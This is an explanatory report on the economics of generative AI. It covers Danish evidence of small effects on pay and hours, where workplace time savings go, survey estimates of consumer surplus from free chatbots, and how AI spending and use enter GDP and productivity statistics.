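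In the first version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week. This is far below the 15% or more in many experiments. They point out that experimenters tend to choose the occupations with the largest gains, and that many ordinary workers lack the training and support that participants in experiments get.

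Only 3–7% of workers' gains reached their pay. If someone earning $60,000 a year saved 2.8% of their working time, that time would be worth $1,680 a year, and their annual pay would rise by $50 to $118.

Chatbot users earn more than similar colleagues. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the March 2026 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) put the difference at about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for other users. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and when the researchers compared how pay had changed since November 2022, the effect of using a chatbot was close to zero.

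The new version follows workers to December 2024 and rules out average effects above 2% on pay or hours. The 2025 version, with records to June 2024, gave a limit of 1%. Workers could still have received much of the gain. If the average user saves 2.8% of her time, a 2% pay rise, which these results don't rule out, would mean that about 70% of the gain had reached her.

Other results make such a large share unlikely. Pay didn't detectably rise even among workers who said they saved more than an hour a day, which is over a tenth of a normal working day. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

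Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't cut or raise hours by more than 2% either. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no clear link between AI use and employment across industries in Europe and the United States.

If pay and hours stayed the same, any extra output went to employers or their customers. But the Danish study can't show how much extra output there was, because its data on firms' finances stop in 2022. Records of pay and hours would look the same whether a workplace turned the saved hour a week into more sales or got nothing from it.

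Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. This is weak evidence that AI raised their pay, because people often change occupation to earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard add that too few users moved to affect average pay.

### Where the gain goes

Firms tend to describe the benefit of AI as time saved. For example, Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) covers research by the British Chambers of Commerce in which the gains are savings in staff time. Several things can happen to that time before it becomes profit.

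Little of the saved time seems to go to idleness, at least by workers' own account. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they put saved time into other job tasks, about 30% spent some of it on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. But the other tasks may not be worth much. An accountant with a free hour may spend it chasing a small debt she would otherwise have ignored. The firm pays $50 for that hour and may recover $20.

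A bottleneck elsewhere in the firm can cancel the whole gain. Suppose a firm's sales staff draft 12 proposals a week and its lawyers can approve 10. If an AI tool raises the number of drafts to 20, the sales staff are much more productive by their own measures, but the firm still sends out 10 proposals and the lawyers have a longer queue. The software company where pull requests per reviewer doubled had a similar problem, but it kept the work moving by having people check less of it.

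AI also creates work. About 17% of Danish chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where their employers promoted the tools, and about 8% where employers did not. Of those new tasks, 35% involved checking output or complying with rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly in dealing with pupils who had used one.

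Competition can then pass the gain to customers. Suppose a firm sells a service for $100, spending $50 on labour and $40 on everything else. AI cuts the labour needed by 4%, which saves $2 and raises profit from $10 to $12. If rivals with the same tool push the price down to $98, profit returns to $10 and customers get the $2 saving. The firm's output per hour is still 4% higher, but an executive who judged by dollar sales per hour would see only about half of that gain, because the price fell.

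Vendors' fees also take a share of the gains. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, describes organisations as dealing with the cost of AI while still trying to capture more of their workers' individual gains from it. McKinsey sells advice on this problem, but its description fits the Danish results.

In the same survey, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents. Firms find this kind of gain easier to keep. Like cancelling a call-centre contract, it lowers costs immediately, though the firm must pay for tokens and maintain what it builds. The saving is smaller for the economy as a whole than for the firm, because a software company has lost a sale.

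### Whether redesigning work helps

The firm with the queue of proposals could approve more of them by changing how its lawyers work. If AI compared each draft with the standard terms and the lawyers read only the unusual clauses, they might approve 16 a week instead of 10. The sales tool would then be worth having, but only because of that change.

Danish workers use AI much more when their employers support it. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. Workers whose employers encouraged use reported larger gains in time and quality, while those who got training or a company chatbot without encouragement reported smaller ones. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers in those cases may offer the training or chatbot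 mainly to prevent misuse.

Aldasoro and colleagues also find that investment in software, data and staff training increases the productivity gain from AI. In both studies the firms chose how much to invest, so part of the difference may come from better management in general.

The Danish workplaces that did all three things saw no detectable change in pay or employment. They may have raised output instead, or they may have provided tools and training without redesigning work, leaving delays such as the wait for lawyers unchanged. No study here randomly assigned firms to reorganise, so the claim that redesigning work enables the gains rests mostly on reasoning and on evidence from earlier technologies.

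### Late or small

Electricity is the usual precedent for a delay between adopting a technology and benefiting from it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little while the motor drove the same shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the big gains came decades later, once owners gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it.

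The timing of the evidence supports this view. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the executives had answered by January 2026, but most of the spending on agents came later. In the McKinsey survey, the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Some of the new work Danish employees reported, such as writing a firm's AI policy, is also temporary.

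Use was also still light. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If AI let them do 50% more in that time, it would save 0.9 hours, so a firm that put all the saved time to good use would gain just over 2% of a 40-hour week. A small effect from so little use is hardly any evidence of what happens when agents do a large part of the work.

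The argument that AI's effects are small rather than delayed starts with a similar multiplication. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity (in his case, output for given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks where firms could profitably use AI, about 4.6%, by the estimated cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. Even a large saving on a task adds little to the whole economy if the task is a small part of it.

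Several newer results point the same way. Larger and more productive firms adopted AI first, so firms that adopt it later may well gain less, as small European firms already do. In Denmark, AI had no more effect on the pay of heavy users than on that of light users. Most executives expect AI to have no effect even over the next three years, although they know about agents and have good reason to hope for savings.

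But Acemoglu's inputs date from when chatbots answered one question at a time. If agents could profitably take on tasks making up 20% of the economy and cut their cost by 30%, the same multiplication would give a gain of 6%. Coding agents are already much more capable than those chatbots, and the gains at Microsoft were in addition to those from older tools.

The delay argument is therefore stronger for firms where programming or customer support is a large part of the business than for offices where each person saves a few scattered minutes on email.

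Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey twice a year from 2026, which will help test whether AI's effects are merely delayed. If they are, the share of executives reporting no impact should fall well below 89% as agents spread. If the share is still near 89% after two more years, it will be hard to argue that the effects just need more time.

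## Free chatbots: what they are worth to people who pay nothing

Most of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so economists can't tell from the price how much the help is worth to these users. They have to ask people, and the answers depend a good deal on which question they ask.

### Value, price and revenue for five people

Suppose five people would pay at most $50, $25, $20, $8 and $2 for a month of a chatbot. At a price of $20, three of them buy it and the seller takes in $60. The first buyer gets something worth $50 to her for $20, so her consumer surplus is $30. The second buyer's surplus is $5, and the third's is zero.

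| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | $50 | $0 |
| $25 | 2 | $50 | $25 |
| $20 | 3 | $60 | $35 |
| $8 | 4 | $32 | $71 |
| $0 | 5 | $0 | $105 |

To maximize revenue, a seller would charge $20. Giving the chatbot away instead would cost the seller $60 a month and triple the users' surplus. A demand curve shows how many people would buy a product at each price, and the area under it is the product's total value to its users.

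### Paying people to give something up

In practice nobody knows the five values, and it is awkward to ask people what they would pay for something they already get free. *How much is social media worth?* therefore used auctions in which users bid the payment they would need to stop using Facebook.

In a choice experiment, people only have to accept or refuse an offer. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered each of a large group of American Facebook users a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off the site for a month. They told participants that they would carry out one choice in every 200, and they paid the people selected only after checking that they had stayed off. Someone who needed $40 to give up Facebook therefore had no reason to refuse $50 or accept $30. In 2016, half the users would have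 given up Facebook for a month for about $48.

Different people get different offers, so the share who refuse at each amount gives the demand curve. A user who would accept no less than $50 refuses every smaller offer, so adding up the shares who refuse at each dollar amount gives the average value per user. For the five people above, the average is $21.

The method also works for subscribers. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* that people who give up a paid product save its price, so the payment they ask for in return is already net of that price. Someone who pays $20 for ChatGPT Plus and values it at $50 should ask for $30.

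### The $97 billion estimate and its successors

In August 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Americans had gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

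Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* describes a survey of 2,000 people, which found that users would need to be paid an average of $98 to give up all AI tools for a month. Multiplying $98 by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives about $97 billion a year.

The value users place on AI tools varies widely. About 44% of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1, while 28% would have refused $150 and 12% would have refused $400. Linear interpolation between the seven data points that Collis gives puts the average at $98, and the 28% who would have refused $150 account for more than nine-tenths of it.

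The date of the $98 estimate is uncertain. Collis places the survey at the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) dates the estimate to July 2025 and reports that a smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents. If the paper is right, the $97 billion combines 2024's users with 2025's value per user, and the true figure for 2024 was probably lower.

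| Value measured in | Average per month | Median per month | US users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly below March | Not given here | Over 122 million | $183 billion |

The first two rows come from the 2026 paper and the third from Nguyen's update, except for the number of users in July 2026, which is calculated from the total. The count covers only adults under 65. Growth since March has come from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

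### What American consumers pay

Very few Americans pay for AI themselves. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found a similar share, about 3%, among Bank of America households, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a PNC Bank figure of about 2% of households.

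If 2.9% of some 270 million American adults pay $30 a month, they spend $2.8 billion a year, plus whatever the few on expensive plans add. The estimated surplus is about 65 times as large. Card records may miss subscriptions bought through an app store, so actual spending could be well above $2.8 billion. OpenAI alone takes in about $20 billion a year from consumers worldwide. Even if Americans paid half of that, the surplus would be 18 times as large as their spending.

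The card records also cast doubt on the survey. If 2.9% of adults pay and 56% use AI, about one user in 20 pays. In the March 2026 survey, one in four had a paid subscription. The question allowed subscriptions provided by an employer, and some were, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who answer online surveys use AI more heavily than most. Regular users' median value was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users', so a sample with too many regular users would inflate the total.

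### Being paid to quit and paying to keep

People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and for free digital products the gap can be very large. In their 2019 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. They also had people repeatedly pick the best and worst options from sets of possible losses, which they consider closer to measuring what people would pay. In that ranking, losing search engines for a year was preferable to earning $1,000 less, and losing Facebook for a year was preferable to earning $100 less.

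The authors reply that compensation is the right measure for something people already have, and that people asked to pay for a free product may give a low figure in protest. They also found a correlation of 0.91 between the two methods' results. This supports using the surveys to rank products, and perhaps to follow changes over time, but it does little to establish how much the products are worth.

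The Facebook experiments imply a median value of about $500 for a year, at least five times what the ranking suggests. If the same gap applied to AI, the $183 billion would shrink to less than $37 billion, still several times what consumers pay. The gap found for search engines, at least seventeenfold, would reduce it to under $11 billion, close to what consumers pay.

On the other hand, the AI survey may have produced too low a figure, because its question was purely hypothetical. Collis reports that people asked for 3.5 times as much to give up Facebook when the choice was real, but nobody seems to have run an experiment with real choices for AI. *Accounting for free goods in GDP*, a blog post from November 2025, wrongly assumed that the AI survey, like the Facebook experiment, made some participants act on their choices.

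### A few very high answers

In March 2026, 12% of users refused even the largest offer, $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each of these users at $500, a cap they describe as conservative. Even with this cap, these users account for $60 of the $124.50 average.

Some of the people who refused surely meant it, but others may have refused without thinking about the sum, and each such answer counts as $500. If one respondent in 20 did this, the average would rise by up to $25. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check, but fewer than 0.3% failed, and the check wouldn't catch someone who read the question and disliked the idea of being bought off.

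The median is much less sensitive to such answers. Half of American users would give up AI for a month for about the price of lunch, which is hard to reconcile with claims that people can't live without it. But calculating the total value still requires the average, because a few people may really gain a great deal.

Multiplying a month's value by 12 to get a year's is also a guess. The 2026 paper suggests that losing AI for a year might be worse for people than losing it for twelve separate months. But in *GDP-B*, an earlier paper by some of the same authors, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found that people wanted only about ten times as much money to give up Facebook for a year as for a month. At that ratio, the latest total would be about $153 billion.

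### Rivals, work and regret

Survey respondents were asked about losing all AI tools at once, so the result measures the value of the tools together, not of ChatGPT alone. A user who would want $100 to give up every chatbot might want only $5 to give up ChatGPT, because Gemini would do nearly as well. Egan and colleagues found that consumers' preference for any one provider is much weaker than their preference for AI overall. An AI company therefore can't claim the surplus as its own, or expect to collect much of it by raising prices.

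Respondents imagining a month without AI would still have search engines, which lowers the value they place on AI. Losing both would probably be a greater loss than the two separate values added together, since people can use each in place of the other. Search engines also now write AI answers, which blurs the boundary between the two, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may not have had these answers in mind.

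A more serious complication is that nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and they valued it more than others did. A freelance translator who earns an extra $300 a month with a free chatbot would want at least that much to give it up, but her accounts already record the $300 as income. Counting only people who don't use AI for work would probably cut the total by more than half. That would go too far, since people who use AI at work also use it at home, but the published total clearly includes more than private benefit.

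The payment people ask for also leaves out harms that they don't notice or that fall on other people. A student may want $100 to give up a chatbot during exam month even if using it means they learn less. If students use chatbots partly to keep up with classmates who do, they might be no worse off if everyone stopped. The 2019 paper argues that the same is true of anything people buy, and that an experiment could remind participants of the harms before they choose. This is a fair defence of the method, but the AI surveys gave no such reminder.

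Critics also object that users of free products give up their data and attention in exchange. *GDP-B* has a good reply to this. Someone who resents the adverts in ChatGPT will ask for less to give it up, so the amount they ask for already allows for the nuisance.

### Time saved at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from home computers in the United States from 2021 to 2024 to study what people did, rather than surveys of what they think AI is worth to them.

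Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers scored each household by how much of its 2021 browsing went to sites that a chatbot could replace, such as study aids and encyclopedias. The score predicts which households later adopted ChatGPT, but ChatGPT can't have affected the score because it wasn't released until late 2022. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households with high and low scores.

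The researchers estimate that adopters spent much more time on leisure sites and about as much time as before on productive sites, which include education, job search, shopping and ChatGPT. Search sites' share of browsing fell by 18 percentage points, and games' share rose by 10. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing was productive. The researchers conclude that AI made online chores 76% to 176% more efficient and that people used the time they saved for leisure.

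The shift away from search is believable, but the efficiency figure isn't reliable. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of having used ChatGPT and about 4% more leisure browsing. Attributing the whole 4% to those few additional households implies that their leisure browsing grew about 4.5-fold, with a margin of error from roughly 10% more to 18 times as much.

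Time on productive sites also didn't fall, so households didn't literally free up any browsing time. The extra leisure must have come from time on phones or offline, which the data don't cover. The researchers infer a gain in efficiency because people who spend more time online normally do more chores there too, but these households didn't. The size of the gain depends on their model, and it falls to about 1% under some of the assumptions they consider.

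The researchers give the example of a dripping tap. Understanding the problem might take 20 to 30 minutes with forums and videos, or two minutes with a chatbot. At $20 an hour, the median user's $11.48 a month is worth about 35 minutes of saved time, or one or two such problems. The average of $124.50 would require saving more than six hours a month, which is plausible for a heavy user but not for most people.

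This time generates no revenue, because the householder doesn't sell the half-hour and the chatbot's owner doesn't charge for it. It doesn't raise measured productivity either, because repairing one's own tap counts as neither output nor paid work.

### Low revenue and high value

Consumer AI earns less than business AI, but that doesn't show it matters less. In the five-person example, revenue was zero at the price where users gained most. Competition has a similar effect. Egan and colleagues expect close substitutes to limit what AI companies can charge and to leave consumers with a large share of the benefit, so low consumer revenue may partly reflect how easily people can switch.

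The economist William Nordhaus, whom the 2019 paper cites, estimated a similarly lopsided division for past innovation, with producers keeping only about 2% of the gains. The surplus from AI could be several times smaller than the published estimates and still exceed what American consumers pay.

Comparing the $183 billion of consumer surplus with revenue from business customers doesn't show that consumer AI matters more, because revenue leaves out whatever firms gain beyond what they pay.

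## National accounts: how each kind of use enters GDP and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is GDP, adjusted for price changes, per hour worked. A million dollars spent on AI can add the full amount to GDP or nothing, depending on who spends it and in which country.

### A million dollars of AI, used in three ways

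Statisticians avoid double counting in GDP by adding up only what final users buy: household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. They can reach the same total by adding up value added, which is each firm's sales minus its intermediate inputs. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, apply both methods to AI. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. In one example, a software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells a custom program for $100. The company adds $75 of value and the AI vendor adds $25, so the contribution to GDP is $100, the same as if the company had written the program without AI.

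In an invented example, a law firm sells households $10 million of legal work a year on wills, divorces and house purchases. It buys $2 million of rent, electricity and other inputs, pays $6 million in wages and keeps $2 million as profit. The firm's value added is $8 million and its suppliers' is $2 million, which add up to the $10 million that households paid.

Now the firm buys $1 million of tokens and gains nothing from them. Its value added drops to $7 million, the AI vendor's rises by $1 million, and GDP stays the same. The vendor's income comes out of the law firm's profit. (The vendor has inputs too, such as energy and cloud computing, as BEA (2026) explains, but that money is value added for its own suppliers.)

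If the tokens let the firm cancel a $1 million subscription to a legal database, its value added recovers to $8 million, but the database company loses $1 million. GDP rises only if the database company's staff produce something else, or if the law firm's clients get more for their money.

When households spend $1 million on chatbot subscriptions, statisticians count it as consumption straight away, whether or not the chatbot does the households any good. The spending raises GDP by $1 million unless the households spend less on something else.

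Free use adds nothing directly to GDP because it involves no sale. Advertising brings the vendor money, but if a shoe company spends $1 million on ads in ChatGPT, that spending is an intermediate input, like the law firm's tokens. The ads raise GDP if they lead people to buy more shoes without buying less of something else. If the company raises its prices to pay for the ads, GDP in current dollars goes up, but statisticians treat the increase as inflation.

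Some business purchases of AI count toward GDP at once. If a telecoms company pays $100 for a customer service program with AI built in, Highfill and colleagues record $100 of investment, because the company will use the program for years. Tokens are used up as soon as the model has processed them, so spending on them doesn't count as investment.

Sales abroad also add to GDP at once, even when the buyer is a firm. If the law firm is in Munich and the vendor in San Francisco, the tokens are an American export and add $1 million to US GDP. German GDP falls by $1 million, because the firm has a new cost and no German company has the matching income. A country that imports its AI therefore needs some gain from using it just to keep GDP from falling. In practice the vendor may book the sale through a subsidiary in a third country. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence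 in the UK economy using a thematic account* lists residency and ownership among the unsolved problems.

### When the law firm saves labour

Suppose the tokens save the law firm 20,000 of its 100,000 working hours, a saving worth $1.2 million at $60 an hour. The effect on GDP and productivity depends on how the firm responds.

| Invented example, $ million a year | Before AI | AI, no gain | Fewer hours | Fewer hours, lower prices | More output |
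|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to households (contribution to GDP) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| Tokens | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other inputs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wages | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Profit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Contribution to GDP at the old prices | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Firm's value added per hour at the old prices | $80 | $70 | $87.50 | $87.50 | $95 |

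If the firm cuts hours, it does 25% more legal work per hour, but its value added per hour rises by only 9%, because it now pays for AI tokens as well as lawyers. GDP doesn't change until the people who left produce something elsewhere. If the firm instead keeps everyone on full pay and lets them go home early, official surveys may keep recording their contracted hours, in which case measured productivity won't rise either.

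Competition may force the firm to cut its prices by 2%. Its clients then get the same legal work for $9.8 million, and GDP in current dollars falls. A good price index would fall too, leaving real GDP unchanged. But if the firm cut its prices by charging the old hourly rate for fewer hours, an index based on lawyers' hourly rates would not fall, and statisticians would wrongly record a drop in output.

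GDP rises clearly only if the law firm keeps its staff and does 25% more work, which requires households to buy that much more legal work, such as wills and divorces. If the clients are companies, even the extra work is an intermediate input. For example, if two companies pay their lawyers more to send each other longer letters drafted with AI, the lawyers' sales rise and the companies' value added falls by the same amount.

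### Token prices and quality

Statisticians need price indexes to turn spending into real output, but government agencies don't collect prices specifically for AI products. The tables behind American GDP also have no category for AI, although they track three types of powered saw blade for woodworking, according to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*.

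A price index for a product that keeps improving has to hold quality constant. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, gives the example of computers, for which the official consumer price index fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that a machine with the features of a standard 2005 model would have cost a quarter as much in 2018, although few people paid three-quarters less for a computer.

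In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a similar index for language models. They sorted the models on OpenRouter into tiers by benchmark score and tracked the lowest price per token in each tier. For models of the same ability, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by less, about 94% a year. An answer that cost $1 would cost about 6 cents a year later (2.2 ÷ 35).

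By contrast, the official price index for everything software publishers sell was 97.6 in January 2026, against 100 in December 1997, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). BEA adjusts such figures for quality before using them, but an adjustment designed for office software is unlikely to approach 94% a year.

A better index would change GDP less than those numbers suggest. If statisticians decided that the law firm's $1 million now bought 16 times as much AI as last year, the vendor's real output would be 16 times as large, but so would the law firm's real input of AI. The two changes would cancel in GDP, while measured productivity would rise for AI vendors and fall for law firms. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that errors in measuring inputs end up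 in total factor productivity, which is output for given amounts of labour, capital and other inputs.

The errors don't cancel for households, investment or exports. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed directly into final output, which they call an upper bound. The 2025 figure covers AI services worth $164 billion, most of which firms presumably bought. If American households spent $10 billion on these services, a generous estimate, their share of the 4 points would be about a quarter of a point.

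Even that assumes that a model with a much better benchmark score is worth correspondingly more to its user, but someone who asks for a recipe may not notice the difference. McKelvey and Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, acknowledge this problem. They don't claim that mismeasuring AI materially affects headline GDP today, but they are concerned about what happens if AI begins to replace labour on a large scale.

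### Software that firms write for themselves

Companies also write software for their own use, and statisticians count this software as investment. It has no market price because it isn't sold, so statisticians value it largely by what it cost to make, mainly programmers' pay.

Suppose a bank needs ten programmers for a year, at $200,000 each, to write a fraud-detection program. The program enters GDP as $2 million of investment. With coding agents, four programmers and $200,000 of tokens produce an identical program, which enters as $1 million. If the bank spends the other $1 million on a second program, it gets two programs instead of one, but measured investment is still $2 million.

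If AI halves the cost of the software a firm writes for itself, measured real investment stays the same only if the price index also falls by half, but an index that mostly follows programmers' wages would rise. The distortion can be larger when a firm stops buying software and builds its own, as some organisations in McKinsey's survey had done. If a firm replaces a $500,000 licence that lasts several years with software it builds for $50,000, the investment recorded falls from $500,000 to $50,000.

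Tokens used to write in-house software belong in GDP, unlike the law firm's tokens, because they are part of the cost of an asset. But statisticians base their estimates of that cost mainly on the number and pay of programmers, so they may miss some of the fast-growing spending on tokens.

### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts AI may have to rewrite its procedures, tidy its records and retrain its staff. These changes can last as long as a computer does, yet statisticians treat most of their cost as a current expense. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that this accounting partly explains the J-curve, because it makes measured productivity too low while firms reorganise and too high afterwards.

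Suppose that, before buying any tokens, the law firm spends 5,000 of its 100,000 hours redesigning how it works, and its sales fall to $9.5 million. Value added per hour drops from $80 to $75. If statisticians counted the $300,000 of staff time as investment, the figure would be $78. The new procedures later let the firm do $10.5 million of work in the same hours, which raises value added per hour to $85. The whole increase appears to have required no investment, though part of it is the return on those 5,000 hours.

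In the J-curve argument, the statistics miss only the output that firms put into reorganising. If firms across the economy devote 1% of working hours to it, measured productivity will be about 1% too low. Measured growth will be too low only while that share is rising. The argument can therefore explain a modest delay before gains appear in the statistics, but unmeasured investment would have to be very large to account for a missing boom.

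Computers are a more recent precedent than electric motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Highfill and Samuels say it took about 13 years for economists to agree on how much computers had contributed. The statistics caused part of the delay, because BEA did not treat software as investment until 1999. Firms also began producing and buying far more computers in the 1990s. Economists eventually attributed over a quarter of US growth in that period to making and investing in information technology, but they found little evidence of wider spillovers from its use. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also say that revolutionary technologies have historically been adopted slowly, though they expect generative AI to raise productivity.

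### Building data centres and using AI

Most of AI's visible effect on GDP so far comes from building it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the sums spent on data centres in 2025 as formidable. If a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and $6 billion of that goes on imported equipment, US GDP rises by $4 billion that year. Building an identical one the next year keeps GDP at the higher level but adds nothing to growth.

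Imports offset much of what the AI investment boom adds to American GDP growth. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic. Memory chips are one example of the imported goods. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type, according to Federal Reserve research (2026).

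Research on new models also counts as investment. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing used for AI research and training in the United States was worth $110 billion in 2025. This spending adds to GDP even if the resulting model never earns a profit.

None of this shows that AI has made its users more productive. A data centre adds the same amount to GDP during construction whether it later serves many law firms or stands empty. Once it opens, how its services enter GDP depends on whether firms, households or foreigners buy them, as with the tokens in the example.

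BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy this year (Arora, 2026), and in the autumn BEA still described them as planned. They will cover the production of AI, including data centres and the development of algorithms, so they won't measure how much its users gain.

### Three estimates for the whole economy

Economists disagree widely about the gains from using AI. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Acemoglu as finding it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" and Brynjolfsson as expecting the potential for massive ones. Much of the disagreement comes down to a multiplication:

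Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × labour saved on those tasks × labour's share of costs

If AI helps with 10% of tasks and saves 30% of the labour on them, and labour makes up 60% of costs, total factor productivity rises by 1.8%.

Acemoglu's 2024 limit of 0.66% starts from the finding that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumed that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those tasks within a decade, and used early experiments to estimate a labour saving of 27%.

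Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers in late 2024 how much time AI saved them. The reported savings came to 1.4% of all working hours, including those of people who didn't use AI. The answers also implied that workers got about a third more done in each hour they used AI. Together, these figures are equivalent to saving a quarter of the time on 5.6% of all work.

In November 2025 Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic projected that today's models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade, if firms everywhere adopted them. With a labour share of 60%, that is about 1.1 points a year of total factor productivity, or 11% over ten years. The formula gives that result if AI affects 23%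 of tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks affected | Labour saved | Labour share | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, by late 2024 | 5.6% | 25% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, over ten years | 23% | 80% | 60% | 11% |

(Bick, Blandin and Deming's own model turns the hours saved into a 1.1% rise in labour productivity.)

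Anthropic's figure is about 17 times Acemoglu's. Its larger share of tasks accounts for a factor of five, and its larger labour saving for a factor of three. Most of the difference in task share comes from Acemoglu's assumption that firms can profitably use AI for only 23% of the tasks it could affect. Without that assumption, his share would be 20%, close to Anthropic's.

That 23% looks too low today. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision systems, which recognise objects in images and which firms often had to build for each job at considerable expense. Anyone can try a chatbot on a new task for a few cents. If the workers' answers are right, the gain had already exceeded his limit for the whole decade by late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's launch. Even if they saved only half as much as they reported, the gain had reached nearly two-thirds of that limit.

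Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time it saved people, and the resulting figure of 80% is probably too high. Claude couldn't observe the time people spent checking and correcting its work after the conversation ended. People also bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the saving on the rest of their work would be smaller. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

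The survey relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save, which can be wrong. METR's programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The survey also assumes that people turn saved time into output, which the evidence from whole firms doesn't yet support. But it covers what workers across the economy do with AI, and it includes the many who never use it. The gain seems likely to fall between the two ten-year estimates, and agents have probably raised both the share of tasks affected and the saving since all three estimates were made.

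### What the productivity statistics show

Labour productivity in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Output per hour rose by about 0.9% in the quarter itself, and the annual rate is what that pace would produce over a year. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

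The annual figure is solid but continues an earlier trend. Productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year from the start of the current business cycle in late 2019 to the end of 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year in the previous cycle. Growth was thus about 0.7 percentage points faster, but it did not accelerate further in the year when spending on agents rose sharply.

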